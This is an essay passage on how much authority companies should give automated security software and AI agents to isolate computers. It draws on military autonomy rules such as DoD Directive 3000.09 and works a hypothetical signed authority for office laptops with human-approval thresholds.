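A network often has no single mode to display, because the antivirus program may isolate laptops, the firewall may block addresses and the login system may lock accounts, each with its own settings. An analyst needs one list of everything these products are allowed to do on their own. She also needs a live record of what they have just done, labeled as the software's work so that she doesn't mistake it for the attacker's. Analysts made that mistake in one of the incidents Enriquez describes. A message on the isolated laptop giving the reason and a number to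 call would also help.

A hold prevents a launch when someone meant only to prepare for one. On Aegis it is a key, and on Patriot it is now the Weapon Safe setting. A company can do much the same by withholding its software's permission to isolate anything until an order names the action, the machines and the time. This matters more with agents that take instructions in ordinary language, because "Deal with the infected machines" could mean isolate them, wipe them or write a report about them. "Isolate the 12 laptops on this list until 6 p.m." is much harder to misunderstand.

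The ship's key is harder for an enemy to tamper with than this arrangement. An enemy pilot can't turn a key aboard a cruiser, but an intruder with a stolen administrator's password might be able to put the hold on and disable the defence before attacking. Directive 3000.09 calls for protection against tampering appropriate to the harm it could cause. For a company, that might mean requiring two people to approve any change to the hold and sending a message to someone's phone whenever it changes.

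### A second source of identification

A second source is meant to catch a mistake in the first, as seeing the other Tornado's IFF reply might have done. Companies already have many records that could serve as one, such as the schedule of planned IT work, the leave calendar and the log of who has entered the building. Software can check these in seconds, so they are useful even when there is no time to phone anyone.

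Entries in a schedule of planned work are much easier to forge than an encrypted IFF reply. An intruder who controls an administrator's account could add "encrypt archive, 2 a.m." to the schedule. The company therefore shouldn't let a schedule entry cancel an alert. If the detector reports an attack when the schedule shows planned work, the software could pass the case to an analyst. A forged entry would then gain the intruder some time, but it wouldn't remove the alert.

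### Surprises in training and testing

Surprise tests teach operators that the system can be wrong, a lesson Patriot's routine drills didn't teach. A security manager can run such tests by planting wrong recommendations among the system's real ones. This is easier than in a missile battery because the planted recommendations blend in with an analyst's daily cases. If they all concern spare computers, approving one does no harm.

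The exercise also measures how often analysts approve wrong requests, a figure most managers don't have. If a company plants 20 wrong requests in a month and its analysts approve 17, human approval is stopping few of the software's mistakes. Twenty is a small sample, but planting many more might lead analysts to hunt for the fakes or to dismiss a real attack as another test.

Off-script tests are meant to find failures in the whole system, including those that appear only when events depart from the plan. The Department of Defense wants confidence that autonomous weapons will work in realistic conditions against adversaries who adapt. For a company, this means hiring people to attack its network and asking them to provoke wrong responses as well as avoid detection. Enriquez provoked a wrong response when he got Defender to lock out a domain administrator. Such tests are easier to run on a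 network than on a missile battery, since staff can reverse most of the effects.

Test results don't stay valid for long, because both the network and the software keep changing. Under the directive, an autonomous weapon that needed senior approval needs it again if its algorithms, targets or intended surroundings change substantially. A security vendor may change its detection rules every day, and a company that retested everything before each update would be exposed to new attacks during the tests. The company could instead let a new rule raise alerts immediately, but act on its own only after a trial on, say, 20 computers. Such a trial would probably have exposed McAfee's 2010 mistake before it reached thousands of machines.

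### Taking authority back

When the Air Force withdrew Patriot's authority to fire in 2003, the batteries could hardly do their main job. One of the Pentagon's AI principles, repeated in Directive 3000.09, is that people must be able to "disengage or deactivate" a system that behaves in unintended ways. People also need a plan for what will do the system's work once it is off.

A company can withdraw the software's authority in small pieces. If the software keeps isolating designers' laptops by mistake, the company can go back to requiring human approval for those laptops and leave the rest of the software's authority in place.

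Taking decisions back from the software requires enough analysts to make them. If the software isolates 60 computers a day and an analyst needs 20 minutes to investigate each case, the analysts would have 20 hours of work a day, or two and a half full shifts. A company that got rid of its night shift after buying the software couldn't do it. A company could check beforehand whether it has enough staff by requiring human approval for every action one day a month, which would also keep its analysts in practice.

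### A written authority for office laptops

Suppose that a company with 2,000 office laptops and 150 servers gives a software agent the following authority. The details and figures are invented.

- The agent may isolate any computer on the IT department's list of office laptops, except those of the staff who would have to correct its mistakes.
- It may do so only if the laptop is encrypting files in bulk or trying one password on many other computers.
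- It may not wipe a laptop, shut it down or disable an account.
- It must alert the analyst on duty at once, and each isolation ends after four hours unless an analyst renews it.
- After ten isolations in an hour, it must stop and ask.
- It may recommend isolating a server, but only an analyst can approve this.
- The head of security signs the authority, which expires after 90 days.

On Tuesday a laptop starts encrypting its own files and then those on a shared server. The agent isolates the laptop within a minute and recommends isolating the server. The analyst sees that the encryption on the server stopped when the laptop lost its connection, and that no other computer is changing files there, so she leaves the server connected. If the agent had isolated it, 300 people would have lost access to their documents.

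On Wednesday a designer encrypts 4,000 drawings to send them to a client. This meets the second condition, so the agent isolates her laptop. She reads the message on her screen, phones the analyst and is back at work 25 minutes later. The alert was false, but the agent acted within its permissions, and the company accepted such mistakes when it wrote the rule. The analyst now has to decide how to prevent a repeat. A permanent exemption for the laptop would also cover an intruder using it, so it would be safer to exempt only that encryption program, in that folder, until the project ends.

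At 9:05 the following Monday, 500 laptops start encrypting files within the same minute. A ransomware gang may have taken over the company's software installation tool, or the IT department may have turned on disk encryption without telling the security team. The agent isolates ten laptops, then stops and alerts the analyst.

She can examine those ten first. All 500 laptops almost certainly have the same problem, so if she finds the IT department's encryption program running on the ten, that probably explains the other 490 too.

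Whether the agent was right to stop depends on how long she takes. Suppose that a real attack would ruin ten more laptops every minute, at $20,000 each, and that wrongly isolating 490 laptops at once would cost $500,000 in lost work. The decision rule then gives these thresholds:

| Time the analyst needs | Harm avoided by acting at once (B) | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | $2,000,000 | 20% |
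| 2 minutes | $400,000 | 56% |

Stopping is better if the chance of a real attack is below the threshold, so a limit of ten isolations makes much more sense when an analyst is at her desk than at three in the morning.

An intruder who knew about the limit could also set off ten harmless alerts, wait for the agent to stop, and then start the real attack. The company could reduce this danger by letting the agent make the backups read-only whenever it reaches its limit. New backups would fail while the agent waited for an answer, but the old ones would stay protected.

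### What official rules require

The Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09 wouldn't apply to this agent even if it defended an Army network. The 2023 version excludes "autonomous or semi-autonomous cyberspace capabilities", and the 2012 version (*DoDD 3000.09*) had already excluded systems for cyberspace operations. The Congressional Research Service still listed the exclusion in March 2026.

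The directive's text may change soon. A presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 required the Pentagon to update it within 90 days and review it every year, according to *Defining Autonomy*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS. The deadline fell in early September. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* described the update as pending in July, and there was no public sign of a new text by early December, so the exclusion apparently still stands.

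CSIS wants the update to treat targeting software as a weapon in its own right and cover any military agent "whose actions can lead to a kill or to destruction". That might include software that destroys an enemy's server, but would hardly include software that disconnects a laptop. The paper doesn't discuss the cyber exclusion. Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) warned in a letter to the defense secretary that a hurried revision could shorten testing or limit commanders' ability to use their own judgement.

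Ending the exclusion would probably mainly require realistic tests, clear displays and a reliable way to switch the software off. Those are worth having, but they wouldn't settle which actions need approval. The directive requires weapons to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which doesn't mean a person must approve every action. Automatic containment would also resemble the local defence against fast attacks that the directive already exempts from senior review.

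On 1 May 2026 CISA (2026), the US civilian cybersecurity agency, announced *Careful Adoption of Agentic Artificial Intelligence (AI) Services*, joint guidance with the National Security Agency (NSA) and agencies in Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. The NSA calls rigorous monitoring and human oversight "essential" and encourages organisations, including those in the defence sector, to adopt the guidance. The guidance is non-binding advice about AI agents in general and is not specific to cyber defence. "Human oversight" could mean a person in the loop or on the loop.

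The Pentagon has a firmer rule for writing software. Under an instruction in force since 8 September 2026, a person must review and approve AI-generated changes to functions critical for security or safety, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*. The instruction doesn't cover responses to attacks. If an agent rewrote the program that selects which laptops to isolate, someone would presumably have to approve the change, but the instruction wouldn't require approval for each isolation that followed.

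Yazdinejad and colleagues compared the work of the G7, the OECD and the United Nations and found that it defines values well but gives no practical guidance for defences that act at machine speed. They propose explicit thresholds at which software must involve a person, such as the ten isolations in the laptop example, and records that let investigators reconstruct each decision.

Even clear rules may have little effect if nobody applies them. In October 2026 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, published a survey of officials on ten Pentagon AI projects. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that three of the ten officials didn't know whether anyone would continuously monitor their project after deployment, although Pentagon guidelines encourage it. Four said their project's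 requirements didn't align with the guidelines. The group that helps teach the guidelines had filled only three of its ten posts. Some of the projects were at an early stage, and the Pentagon has more than 300, so we can't tell from the survey how common the problem is. But it is a reason to ask who will do the monitoring before relying on a rule that requires it.

### How much authority to delegate

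People who want machines to have wider authority point out that waiting for approval also does harm when the attacker is faster. CSIS makes this argument about weapons, writing that "indefinite caution is not a neutral posture" because Russia is already using autonomous systems in Ukraine and learning from them. It proposes starting to experiment in military exercises, which much more cautious people could also accept. In a network, the argument is strong only for the few attacks that move too fast for an analyst to respond.

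Many of those who make this argument about networks, including CrowdStrike and Microsoft, also sell the software. They should still be taken seriously, because they see far more attacks than any one customer does. But a vendor earns money when a customer adopts its product, while the customer usually suffers most of the harm from a mistaken isolation. Vendors do have some reason for caution, because a public failure like McAfee's is bad for business. A buyer might learn more by asking how many automatic actions other customers have had to reverse than by asking about the fastest attack on record.

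CSET and, for the most part, Feaver and Geers would limit machine authority to containment. That protects outsiders, but it applies the same rule to a laptop and a payment server. Yazdinejad and colleagues' version is better because they also want limits on what software may do inside the network.

They also point out that if automatic isolation contributes to a power cut, nobody decided to isolate anything at that moment, and responsibility is spread among designers, vendors, operators and owners. A signed authority helps. In the laptop example, the head of security answers for letting the agent isolate laptops and for accepting a certain number of mistakes. It is less clear who answers if the vendor sent out a faulty update the night before.

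Some people doubt that supervision works at all. ARI argues that a human "on the loop" ends up rubber-stamping the machine's decisions because of automation bias and time pressure. It wants Congress to require at least five seconds for a human decision before an autonomous weapon uses lethal force. Commanders could waive the requirement, and it would not apply to time-critical defences.

Five seconds would guarantee that a person could react, but probably not that they could check anything. The crew that shot down the Tornado had about a minute. The exclusion would presumably also cover Aegis and Patriot in missile defense, the use most like automatic containment. ARI also wants vendors to document a system's known failures and training data before the Pentagon awards a contract, because the conditions for good oversight are largely fixed once a system is in use. This proposal would help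 a company more, since a company also has the most influence over a vendor before signing a contract.

If the doubters are right about analysts, approval for servers is the weakest part of the laptop authority, since the analyst may agree to whatever the agent recommends. The company can test this by planting wrong requests. If she approves nearly all of them, the company could give her fewer cases and more time for each. If that doesn't help, it should stop counting her approval as a protection and bar the agent from proposing to isolate the servers where a mistake would do the most harm.
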